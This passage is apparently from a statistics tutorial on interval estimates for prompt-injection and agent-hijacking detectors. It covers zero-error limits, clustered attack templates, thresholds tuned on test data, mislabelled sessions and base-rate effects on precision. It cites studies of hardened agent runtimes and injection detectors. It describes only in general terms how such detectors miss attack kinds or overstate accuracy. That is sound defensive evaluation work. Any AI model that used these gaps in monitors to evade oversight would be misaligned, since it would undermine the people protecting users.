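If a test yields no errors, the Wilson formula becomes very short. The centre and the half-width are then equal, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

z²/(n + z²), or 3.84/(n + 3.84) at 95%

If the detector in the invented test had raised no false alarms in its 800 benign sessions, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would have been 0.48%. At that rate, a service with 100,000 benign sessions a day would still have about 480 false alarms daily. Similarly, if the detector had caught all 200 attacks, the lower limit on its recall would have been n/(n + 3.84), or 0.981, so it could still be missing nearly one attack in fifty.

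A perfect score in a small test can be weaker evidence than a few errors in a large one. With no false alarms in 100 sessions, the false positive rate could be as high as 3.7%. With 8 false alarms in 800 sessions, it is unlikely to exceed 2%. A buyer who needs a rate below 2.5% has better reason to trust the detector with eight false alarms.

A simpler, widely known rule for zero events is the "rule of three". If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

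For no false alarms in 100 sessions there are thus several upper limits in circulation:

| Method | Upper limit for 0/100 | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 0.0370 | 3.84/n |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson), two-sided 95% | 0.0362 | 3.69/n |
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 0.0295 | 3/n |

The last two rows differ because they apply "95%" differently. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end. A one-sided limit puts the full 5% at the upper end, which is legitimate when the tester only wants to know how high the error rate could be. Both are correct, but the one-sided limit is about a fifth lower for the same data.

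Some authors confuse one-sided and two-sided limits. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a clinical study, uses 3/n for two-sided 95% limits and calls the result conservative. But 3/n is too low for a two-sided limit, which is approximately 3.69/n after a zero count. A report on a detector should state which kind of limit it gives. For a one-sided limit after a zero count, the exact formula is safer than Wilson's. With the one-sided z of 1.645, the Wilson formula gives 0.0263 for 0/100, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.0263 would still have a 7% chance of producing no false alarms, more than the 5% the limit is supposed to allow.

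Unlike the rule of three, the exact formula also works for other confidence levels. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out this advantage for small clinical studies. For example, a one-sided 99% limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/n), or about 4.6/n.

All of these figures are upper limits, and readers should not treat them as estimates. According to the drug safety guide, regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to sort side effects that nobody saw in the trials into frequency classes, which can make an effect look more common than it is. Similarly, "up to 3.7%" after a test with 100 sessions mostly reflects the size of the test.

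*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also raises the question of how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, which no formula can answer. For a detector, that depends on what the benign sessions contained. If all 800 were short chats about the weather, the absence of false alarms is little evidence that the detector would raise none when a user pastes in a long e-mail full of instructions.

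### How many clean sessions a low rate requires

A tester can use the formula for the upper limit to choose a sample size. The test needs at least z²(1 − t)/t items for the Wilson upper limit to be no higher than a target rate t with zero errors. For a target of 0.1%, that is about 3.84 × 999, or 3,838 benign sessions.

| To show that the FPR is at most | Wilson, two-sided | Exact, two-sided | Exact, one-sided |
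|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 72 | 59 |
| 1% | 381 | 368 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3,838 | 3,688 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 38,411 | 36,887 | 29,956 |

Each tenfold reduction in the target requires about ten times as many sessions. Benign sessions are often easy to collect, so a developer may well be able to test 38,000 of them. The same table applies to missed attacks when measuring recall, but those sample sizes are much harder to reach because realistic attacks take work to create. To show that a detector misses at most 1% of attacks, a tester would need 381 attacks and no misses.

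These numbers are minimums, because they assume that no error occurs. One false alarm in 3,838 sessions would raise the Wilson limit from 0.10% to 0.15%, and the tester would then need about 5,660 sessions to get back to 0.10%. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 15% chance of getting through 3,838 sessions without a false alarm. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 68%. A tester who wants to demonstrate a rate of 0.1% should therefore plan for well over 3,838 sessions unless the detector is far better than the target.

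The tester should also fix the number of sessions in advance. If the tester keeps adding sessions until the limit looks good, or stops just before the next false alarm seems due, the interval no longer has the coverage that the formula assumes.

### A detector without false alarms

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) reports zero false positives in tests of two sizes and gives Wilson limits for them. The paper compares OpenClaw, an open-source program through which a language model sends messages and uses tools for its user, with two modified versions that add security checks. Metere also wrote the earlier paper that introduced the modified software. The tests covered four kinds of failure, such as messages that try to override the model's instructions and messages that leak passwords or other secrets. In the main test, with 100 harmless messages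 for each kind of failure on each of two chat services, the added checks blocked every attack and no harmless message. In a larger test, with 10,000 harmless messages for each kind, the filters that examine messages and records again produced no false positives.

The paper rightly prefers the Wilson interval because the Wald interval would collapse to a point. Its upper limits are easy to recompute:

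| Harmless messages, no false alarms | Limit in the paper | Wilson limit | Exact two-sided limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.0370 | 0.0362 |
| 10,000 | 0.000384 | 0.000384 | 0.000369 |
| 1,000,000 (hypothetical) | 0.0000037 | 0.00000384 | 0.00000369 |

The limit for 10,000 messages is right. The other two match the exact interval instead of Wilson's, which suggests the paper mixed the two methods. The discrepancy is too small to affect any decision.

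The same check shows that one denominator is unclear. For messages written by various language models, the paper says it calculated each false positive rate from 100 harmless messages, and it gives most of the rates as 0.000 with an upper limit of 0.02. But zero errors in 100 messages gives an upper limit of 0.04. A limit of 0.02 requires about 200 messages, which would fit 100 on each of the two chat services. One rate is 0.035, which is 7 in 200 and could not have come from 100 messages.

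Metere's results also include a perfect score that means very little. The attack messages in this part of the study came from language models, many of which refused to write them. For leaked secrets, one model supplied only three usable attacks. The filters blocked all three, for a recall of 1.000 with a Wilson interval from 0.44 to 1.00. Metere warns against ranking such results against those with larger samples.

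Going from 100 harmless messages to 10,000 lowers the upper limit from 3.7% to 0.04%. On a service with 100,000 harmless messages a day, that lowers the limit from 3,700 false alarms a day to 38. These limits apply only to messages like those in the test. The 10,000 harmless messages for each kind of failure were variations on four templates, so they cannot be treated as 10,000 independent samples of real traffic.

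Such a limit applies only to the setup tested, as the larger test shows. When one of the modified versions ran with an added monitor for unusual behaviour, it flagged between 8,472 and 10,000 of the 10,000 harmless messages for each kind of failure. Metere attributes this to the test's rate of about 250 messages a second, which the monitor treated as suspicious, and expects no such alarms at normal speed. That may well be right, but the zero false alarms from the filters alone cannot confirm it.

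## When is a Wilson interval too narrow?

The Wilson formula assumes that the 200 attacks are independent and that the detector has the same true recall on all of them. It also assumes that the tester fixed the threshold before looking at the results and labelled every session correctly. If any of these assumptions is false, the interval will usually be too narrow or in the wrong place.

### Attacks that share a template

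Suppose a tester avoids the work of writing 200 different attacks by writing 20 templates and making 10 variants of each with different names, dates and amounts. A detector that catches one variant will probably catch the other nine, so the test provides much less information than 200 unrelated attacks would. According to *Geostatistical analysis and mapping of malaria risk in children of Mozambique*, which uses survey data with the same problem, the Wilson interval suits simple random samples and does not account for clustering.

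Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* defines this as the variance of an estimate under the actual design, divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of m items it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the results within a group are. It is 0 if the results for two variants of one template are no more alike than those for two attacks from different templates, and 1 if the detector always catches either every variant of a template or none. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent items would be equally informative.

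With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 200 attacks carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. Putting 36 attacks and the same recall of 0.92 into the Wilson formula gives an interval from 0.79 to 0.97.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of attacks | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 0.85 to 0.96 |
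| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.72 to 0.98 |

The tester needs more templates, because more variants of the existing ones would barely help. With 100 variants of each template, the test would have 2,000 attacks, but at ρ = 0.5 they would give only about as much information as 40 independent ones.

Even a small ρ matters when the groups are large. *AgentDrift* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of hijacked agents, contains 12,536 sessions built on 250 task templates, or about 50 sessions each. If ρ were 0.05, those sessions would give about as much information as 3,600 independent ones. For Metere's 10,000 harmless messages from four templates, a ρ of 0.01 would reduce the effective number to about 385 and raise the upper limit on the false positive rate from 0.04% to 1%. Nobody can estimate ρ from that test, because the filter raised no false alarms and so gave the same result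 on every message.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

When the test contains enough errors, the tester can measure the dependence instead of guessing ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for language model evaluations. The method starts with the ordinary variance of the average and adds a term for each pair of items in the same group. The term is positive if both results lie on the same side of the average, so groups whose items tend to succeed or fail together increase the standard error.

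For equal groups, the sum is short enough to do by hand. At a recall of 0.92, the detector catches 9.2 variants per template on average. Suppose that all 16 misses come from two templates, with 10 from one and 6 from the other. Those templates fall short of the average by 9.2 and 5.2 catches, and the other 18 exceed it by 0.8 each. The squares of these deviations add up to 123.2, and √123.2/200 gives a standard error of 0.0555. The ordinary standard error is 0.0192.

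Adding and subtracting 1.96 of these standard errors would give an impossible upper limit of 1.03. It is better to convert the clustered standard error into a design effect, (0.0555/0.0192)² = 8.4, and use the effective number of attacks, 24, in the Wilson formula. That gives an interval from 0.75 to 0.98. If the 16 misses had come from 16 different templates, the clustered standard error would have been only 0.0089, less than the ordinary 0.0192. With so few templates, such a low value may well be luck, and the tester should keep the ordinary interval.

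Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math questions in several languages. The last column below is calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
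| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its result is less precise than it would be with a third as many questions sampled independently. Miller therefore recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

The cluster bootstrap does the same job by simulation. The tester draws 20 templates at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all 10 variants of each. The tester then computes recall on this new sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a function for this.

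Both methods use the groups in the test to estimate how much groups vary, so they need a fair number of groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, significance tests with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly find an effect 8% to 12% of the time.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested 95% intervals on a language model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to make many variants of each school mathematics question. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and counted how often each interval contained the model's score on the full pool.

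| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the score varied more than three times as much in the last row as in the first. The bootstrap's coverage was good with 20 templates but too low with 10. In a second experiment, Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from a few software repositories. The bootstrap's coverage fell to 53% with two repositories. With one, it fell to zero because resampling a single group always returns the same group.

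For tests with few groups, Qiu takes ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark or a pilot study with at least 15 sources, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, this brought coverage of the average score to between 93% and 98%. The tester can't use a typical value of ρ, because ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and 0.04 for the repositories, and it differed between models on the same tasks.

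Another option is a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own success rate. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions, only this model had the right coverage, while the Wilson interval and clustered standard errors did not. The comparison favoured the Bayesian model, since the simulated data came from the same model. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) combines a Bayesian model with groups found from embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. This could help when a test set has no template labels.

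Groups can lie inside larger groups, such as variants of a template that all target one user task. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* describes simulations of households within villages. Intervals that adjusted only for households lost coverage as the differences between villages grew, while those that adjusted for villages performed well when there were many villages. The simulations concerned regression coefficients, not proportions, but they support grouping by the broadest shared source if the test has enough such sources. Abbasi and colleagues do this for AgentDojo by resampling 117 clusters, each containing sessions that share a user task.

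### A threshold chosen on the test data

Suppose the tester sets the threshold after scoring the 800 benign sessions, choosing the eighth-highest score. If no scores are tied, the detector flags exactly 8 of them. The reported false positive rate of 1% is then the tester's choice and isn't evidence about the detector, since it would be the same however good or bad the detector was.

The true false-alarm rate at that threshold still varies from sample to sample. For independent sessions without tied scores, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 793, the same distribution as the eighth smallest of 800 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is 1.0%, and its middle 95% runs from 0.43% to 1.79%. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit for 8 false alarms in 800 sessions is 1.80%, which remains valid because at least 95% of thresholds set this way have a true rate below it.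 The recall interval also remains valid because the tester didn't use the attacks to choose the threshold.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) uses a threshold of this kind for three prompt injection detectors. Each threshold is the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on 399 benign prompts, so each detector has a false positive rate of 0.010 on those same prompts. That is about 4 false alarms, for which the exact one-sided upper limit is 2.3%. The three identical rates therefore don't show that the detectors are equally good at avoiding false alarms.

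Searching for the threshold with the best F1 or the best balance of recall and false alarms is more harmful. The search tends to pick a threshold just below a run of attack scores and just above a run of benign ones, and these runs are partly due to chance. For example, a detector that assigns scores at random has a true recall equal to its true false positive rate at every threshold. But if the tester looks for the largest gap between the two on 200 attacks and 800 benign sessions, the gap will average about 5 percentage points and will exceed 9.7 points in one test in twenty. A Wilson interval around the recall at the chosen threshold does not account for the search.

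The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of sessions and count the errors on another. Abbasi and colleagues set thresholds that caught 80% of the attacks in their training data. On the test data, the six detectors with these thresholds had recalls from 0.68 to 0.80. The largest drop was for a neural network that had also been trained on the training sessions, so the threshold was not the only cause. But recall also fell, to 0.77, for a language model that had not been trained on the benchmark.

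Holding data back makes the intervals wider. If the tester used 400 of the 800 benign sessions to set the threshold and found 4 false alarms in the other 400, the upper Wilson limit would be 2.5% instead of 2.0%. Dividing the sessions into several parts and rotating which are used to set the threshold and which to test it uses all the data, but the results are no longer fully independent.

The split must also keep related items together. Qiu first divided GSM-Symbolic by template within each difficulty level. Most of the roughly 35 original questions in one part also appeared in the other, because the same question had templates at several levels. An attack test has the same problem if variants of one template end up in both parts. If the tester adjusts the threshold after seeing the held-out results, those sessions are no longer held out.

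### Mislabelled sessions

Suppose that 4 of the 800 "benign" sessions are attacks that nobody noticed. With a recall of 0.92, the detector will probably flag all 4. If it does, 4 of its 8 reported false positives are correct alerts, and the true false-positive rate is 4 in 796, or 0.50%, about half the reported rate. The reported Wilson interval, 0.51% to 1.96%, would narrowly exclude the true rate.

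Recall would hardly change, going from 184/200 to 188/204. The false positive rate is much more sensitive because a handful of wrong labels can outnumber the rare false alarms. If a share e of the supposedly benign sessions are attacks, the measured rate is approximately the true rate plus e times the recall. For a detector with a true rate of 0.1%, one hidden attack per thousand sessions would nearly double the measured rate. Testing more sessions from the same source would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

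Labels can easily contain this many errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of numerical estimation questions flagged 5.5% of the answers as possible but unconfirmed errors. Those are not security labels, but if 5.5% of sessions labeled benign were actually attacks, a detector with a recall of 0.92 and no false alarms would appear to have a false positive rate of about 5%.

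The opposite mistake, labeling harmless text as an attack, lowers recall. Biswas first used the full attack set of BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents. Many of its categories are harmless requests, such as recommending a book. The detectors reasonably gave these low scores, but they were counted as missed attacks, which made the detectors look worse than they were. Biswas dropped those categories after noticing the problem in the scores. This risks fitting the test to the detectors, but dropping whole categories by a stated definition is safer than removing individual items that a detector missed.

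Rechecking only the sessions on which the detector and the label disagree can find wrong labels with little work, but it can only improve the detector's measured results. The invented test has 24 such sessions, 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. Each corrected label turns an error into a success, while sessions on which the detector and the label are both wrong are never rechecked.

Rechecking only the flagged sessions causes a similar bias. Suppose 10 attacks are hidden among the 800 sessions labeled benign, and the detector flagged 4 of them. The recheck finds those 4 and gives a recall of 188/204, or 92%. A full recheck would also find the 6 that the detector missed, and recall would be 188/210, or under 90%.

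The tester should therefore also recheck a random sample of the sessions the detector didn't flag, with reviewers who can't see the detector's verdicts. The sample has to be large. If reviewers checked 200 of the 792 true negatives and found no attacks, the other 592 could still contain about a dozen. Twelve hidden misses would lower recall from 188/204 (92%) to 188/216 (87%).

### The best of several detectors

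A tester who compares many detectors and reports the winner will usually overstate its recall. Suppose ten detectors each have a true recall of 0.90, and each faces a separate set of 200 attacks. The best score will be about 0.93 on average, and the chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals misses the true recall is about 40%. If all ten face the same attacks, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so luck raises the winner's score less.

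Subgroups cause the same problem within a single test. If the 200 attacks consist of 20 kinds with 10 of each, and the detector has a true recall of 0.90 on every kind, about seven kinds will show perfect recall, and there is a 77% chance that at least one will show a recall of 0.70 or less. It would be a mistake to report that kind as a weakness, because its low recall is due to chance.

A simple correction divides the permitted error by the number of intervals. With ten detectors, each gets a 99.5% interval, and the interval for 184 catches in 200 widens from 0.87–0.95 to 0.85–0.96. For significance tests, Holm's method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest of ten with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Abbasi and colleagues apply it within groups of comparisons defined beforehand.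 The *evalci* library applies it, or a more lenient method that limits the share of false discoveries, to every pair of models instead of only the pairs a user wants to report.

These corrections widen intervals or make tests stricter, but they don't lower the winner's inflated recall. Testing the winner again on new attacks gives an unbiased estimate of its recall.

When two detectors are tested on the same attacks, comparing their separate intervals can also hide a real difference. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item. Suppose a second detector catches 176 of the 200 attacks, including 2 that the first misses, and the first catches 10 that the second misses. The two Wilson intervals overlap heavily, but the paired 95% interval for the difference of 4 percentage points runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points, because the 188 attacks on which the detectors agree provide no evidence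 about which is better. If the attacks come from templates, this interval must also account for clustering.

### Attacks unlike those in the test

Most detectors catch some kinds of attack more easily than others, so a detector has a single true recall only for a particular mix of attacks. One detector Biswas tested was the larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. At one fixed threshold, it caught 392 of 396 jailbreaks but only 46 of 150 injections that hid an instruction in a document to change the form of the model's output, for example by making it answer in another language. Its recall on both kinds together was 80% (438 of 546), with a Wilson interval from 77% to 83%. The separate recalls, 99% on jailbreaks and 31% on injections, both fall outside that interval, which applies only to a mix in which 73% of the attacks are jailbreaks.

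If the test had contained only the jailbreaks, the interval would have run from 97.4% to 99.6%, and no one could have predicted the 31% from the data. A design effect or a cluster bootstrap could not have revealed the problem, because both measure only how much the tested attacks differ from one another. Treating kinds of attack as groups would help if future kinds were a random sample from the same source, but attackers choose what to send and have reason to prefer the kinds that a detector misses.

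## How does precision change with the attack rate?

A detector's precision can fall sharply on real traffic even if its recall and false positive rate (FPR) are the same as in the test. The invented test had four benign sessions for every attack, but real traffic may have a thousand, and each one could trigger a false alarm. If recall and FPR stay the same, a reader can use them to recalculate precision for a new attack rate.

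### Counting 100,000 sessions

Suppose a service handles 100,000 sessions, of which 100 (0.1%) are attacks. With a recall of 0.92 and an FPR of 1%, the detector flags 92 of the attacks and 999 of the 99,900 benign sessions. Of these 1,091 alerts, 92 are real, so precision is 8.4%, compared with 96% in the test.

The same count works for any attack rate, written π. Attacks make up a share π of all sessions, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. Benign sessions make up the remaining 1 − π, and the detector flags a share of those equal to its FPR. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives

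expected precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

The word "expected" marks the result as a calculation for a stated attack rate rather than a measurement.

| Attack rate | Attacks in 100,000 sessions | True alerts | False alerts | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 18,400 | 800 | 0.958 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 920 | 990 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 92 | 999 | 0.084 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.009 |

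In the last three rows, nearly every session is benign, so false alerts stay close to 1,000 while true alerts fall with the attack rate. F1 falls too, from 0.939 in the test to 0.15 at an attack rate of 0.1%.

At low attack rates, better recall hardly improves precision. If the detector caught every attack, precision at a 0.1% attack rate would rise only from 8.4% to 9.1%. Halving the FPR instead would raise it to almost 16%.

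*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) has a similar table for a hypothetical defence against scammers who use faked voices or video. The defence stops 90% of the scams and interrupts 1% of genuine calls. Its precision is 47.6% if one call in a hundred is a scam, 8.3% if one in a thousand is, and 0.9% if one in ten thousand is. A version that interrupts only 0.1% of genuine calls has a precision of 47.4% at one scam in a thousand. Since real attack rates are rarely known exactly, Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a plausible range.

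### The odds form

The formula is easier to use with odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. An attack rate of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999 that a session is an attack. Dividing the true alerts by the false alerts, instead of by all alerts, gives

odds that an alert is real = π/(1 − π) × recall/FPR

The last fraction is the positive likelihood ratio. For the invented detector it is 0.92/0.01 = 92, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 92. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the odds rise from 1/999 to 92/999, or 0.092, which corresponds to a precision of 0.084. The alert is strong evidence, but an attack is still unlikely because the initial odds were so low.

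This detector's true and false alerts are equally common when the odds of an attack before an alert are 1 to 92, which is an attack rate of 1/93, or 1.08%. If attacks are rarer than that, most of its alerts are false.

The operator can also start from a desired precision P and solve for the FPR:

FPR = recall × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

For half of all alerts to be real at an attack rate of 0.1%, the FPR has to be 0.92/999, or about 0.092%, which is roughly an eleventh of the rate in the invented test. For nine in ten to be real, it has to be about 0.010%. The invented test's 800 benign sessions are too few to establish either rate. A tester would need about 4,170 benign sessions with no false alarms to bring the Wilson upper limit down to 0.092%.

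With odds, a reader can also convert a published precision to another attack rate without knowing the recall or the FPR. This conversion explains why precision in *PIDS-Bench* drops from 0.893 to 0.070. A precision of 0.893 means odds of 8.35 to 1, and multiplying those odds by the 9 benign items per attack gives a likelihood ratio of about 75. With 999 benign items per attack, the odds are 75 to 999, so the precision is 0.070.

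### The base-rate fallacy in computer security

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge evidence without considering how common the thing it points to is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to programs that search a computer's logs for signs of a break-in. He begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

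He then imagines a small installation with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. If ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, 2 of them intrusions, so the attack rate is 0.002%. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

| Recall | FPR | False alarms a day | Precision |
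|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about two thirds |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

At a precision of 2%, Axelsson expects that nobody would care any more when the alarm went off, even with only a hundred false alarms a day. He concludes that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what a detector can achieve, and that the required FPR of about 1 in 100,000 may be out of reach. The invented detector, with its FPR of 1%, would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day at this installation, where there are two intrusions a day.

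*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version Axelsson published in 2000, compares this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best results came close to the requirement, including those of one detector in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Axelsson could not examine the DARPA data because of export restrictions, but he suspected that the benign traffic in the test was too similar to the training traffic to trigger the false alarms a detector would raise in real use.

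Axelsson says his attack rate was a guess, but a large error in it would not change his conclusion. If intrusions were ten times as common, the detector would still need an FPR of 1 in 10,000 for the same precision. He had weaker evidence for how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. He found no experiments on this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cautioned that it would take as much work to prove that detectors could never meet his standard as to prove that they could.

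More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field had forgotten this lesson. His example is a network that received 2.5 terabytes of data a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, a rate he considers typical or even optimistic, would produce about 443,000 false alerts an hour. An analyst can review about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need some 37,000 analysts on duty at all times.

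That staffing figure assumes that an analyst opens every flagged packet separately, although a single download can consist of thousands of packets. Erbacher acknowledges that counting whole sessions would reduce the problem and that filters might remove many duplicates, but he notes that researchers rarely test whether this filtering works. He also cites a survey in which 37% of executives at large companies said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. Respondents estimated that about half were false positives. Evidently, companies either don't run detectors that produce hundreds of thousands of alerts an hour or don't show their analysts the raw output.

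Erbacher's review of terminology is more directly useful. Some papers define the "false alarm rate" as the FPR, others as the share of alerts that are false, and others as the share of attacks missed. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the invented detector's "false alarm rate" could be 1%, 92% or 8%, depending on the definition. Erbacher also found "detection rate" used for both recall and precision. He took many of his examples from the first pages of a Google Scholar search and does not claim to have surveyed the field, so his review does not show how common the confusion is.

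### One detector, three sets of dates

All of these examples calculate precision from assumed rates. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measures it at three prevalences. Its detector searches the prices of a stock-index future for sudden moves that might indicate an economic announcement, and official calendars show whether there was one. The detector ran on three sets of dates: Federal Reserve meetings; the first Friday of each month, when the US government usually publishes its jobs report; and the sixth to sixteenth business days of each month, when it publishes inflation figures.

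In the table below, the recall, the FPR, and the numbers of dates with and without an announcement follow from the published counts and prevalences.

| Dates searched | With announcement | Without | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 0 | 126 | 0 | 0.90 | unknown | 1.00 |
| First Fridays | 164 | 36 | 111 | 11 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
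| Business days 6 to 16 | 165 | 1,404 | 109 | 487 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.183 |

The prevalence was 1.00 in the first set, 0.82 in the second and 0.105 in the third. The detector's precision averaged 0.955 over the first two sets, which would have been a poor prediction for the third, where more than four out of five flagged dates had no announcement. The detector was poor all along, because a scaling error in its code made it flag about a third of ordinary price movements. Precision on the Federal Reserve's dates could not reveal this error, because every date had an announcement and even a detector that flagged everything would have had perfect precision.

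Huang and colleagues report that the precision formula predicted 0.177 for the third set, within 3.3% of the measured 0.183. This is a weaker test than it appears, because they took the prevalence and recall from the third set itself. Only the FPR of 0.361 was derived separately, from a mathematical model of random price movements. If they had taken the FPR from the third set too, the formula would have reproduced the measured precision exactly, because it would only have rearranged the same counts. The close agreement therefore mainly shows that their model of the false alarms was good.

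A harder test is to predict the third set's precision from the first two sets alone. The Federal Reserve's dates provide no information about the FPR, and the first Fridays include only 36 dates without an announcement. The detector flagged 11 of those 36, so the Wilson interval for the FPR runs from 0.18 to 0.47. With the recall from the same Fridays, the predicted precision for the third set is 0.21, with a range of 0.14 to 0.31 from the uncertainty in the FPR alone. Using the recall of 0.90 from the Federal Reserve's dates would raise the prediction to 0.26. These predictions are rough, but they are far better than 0.955.

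The detector looked for price movements, and nobody was trying to evade it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether recall or the FPR would stay the same against attackers. It does show that a high-prevalence test can be badly misleading, because such a test contains few of the benign items that could trigger false alarms.

### Intervals for expected precision

The Wilson interval for precision in the test, 0.920 to 0.979, is calculated as if the 192 alerts were a random sample from an unlimited population of similar alerts. That population has 23 true alerts for every false one only because the tester included one attack for every four benign sessions. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision is about 0.08, far below the interval.

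Applying the Wilson formula to the recalculated counts gives an interval that is too narrow, because the formula treats every alert as an observation. For 92 true alerts out of 1,091, it gives 0.069 to 0.102, but the test produced only eight false alarms, and the other 991 came from multiplication. Scaling the counts up to a million sessions would shrink the interval further without any new data. Van Zaane, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities*, warn against the same mistake in medical studies that test only a sample of the healthy patients and then scale the results up.

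A sound interval has to start from the original four counts. For a stated attack rate, the only uncertain quantity in the odds form is the likelihood ratio, so the tester can calculate an interval for that and convert its limits to precision. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is roughly normally distributed, with a variance of about

1/TP − 1/(TP + FN) + 1/FP − 1/(FP + TN)

For the invented test, the variance of the log likelihood ratio is 1/184 − 1/200 + 1/8 − 1/800 = 0.124, so the standard error is √0.124 = 0.352. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.69. Dividing and multiplying the likelihood ratio of 92 by e^0.69, or about 2, gives an interval from 46 to 184. At an attack rate of 1%, the odds that an alert is real are therefore between 46/99 and 184/99, so precision is between 0.32 and 0.65. At 0.1%, it is between 0.044 and 0.155.

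This is the logit method from Mercaldo, Lau and Zhou's *Confidence intervals for predictive values with an emphasis to case–control studies* (2007). In a case-control study, researchers decide how many sick and how many healthy people to test, just as a detector's tester decides how many attacks and benign sessions to collect. The statistics program MedCalc uses the method as its standard. In simulations for an earlier working paper, *Confidence Intervals for Predictive Values Using Data from a Case Control Study* (2005), the method's 95% intervals contained the true precision 95.4% of the time on average. Those simulations used tests with false positive rates of 10% to 30%, much higher than would be practical for most detectors. But coverage is also just over 95% for the invented test, if its true recall is 0.92 and its true FPR is 1%.

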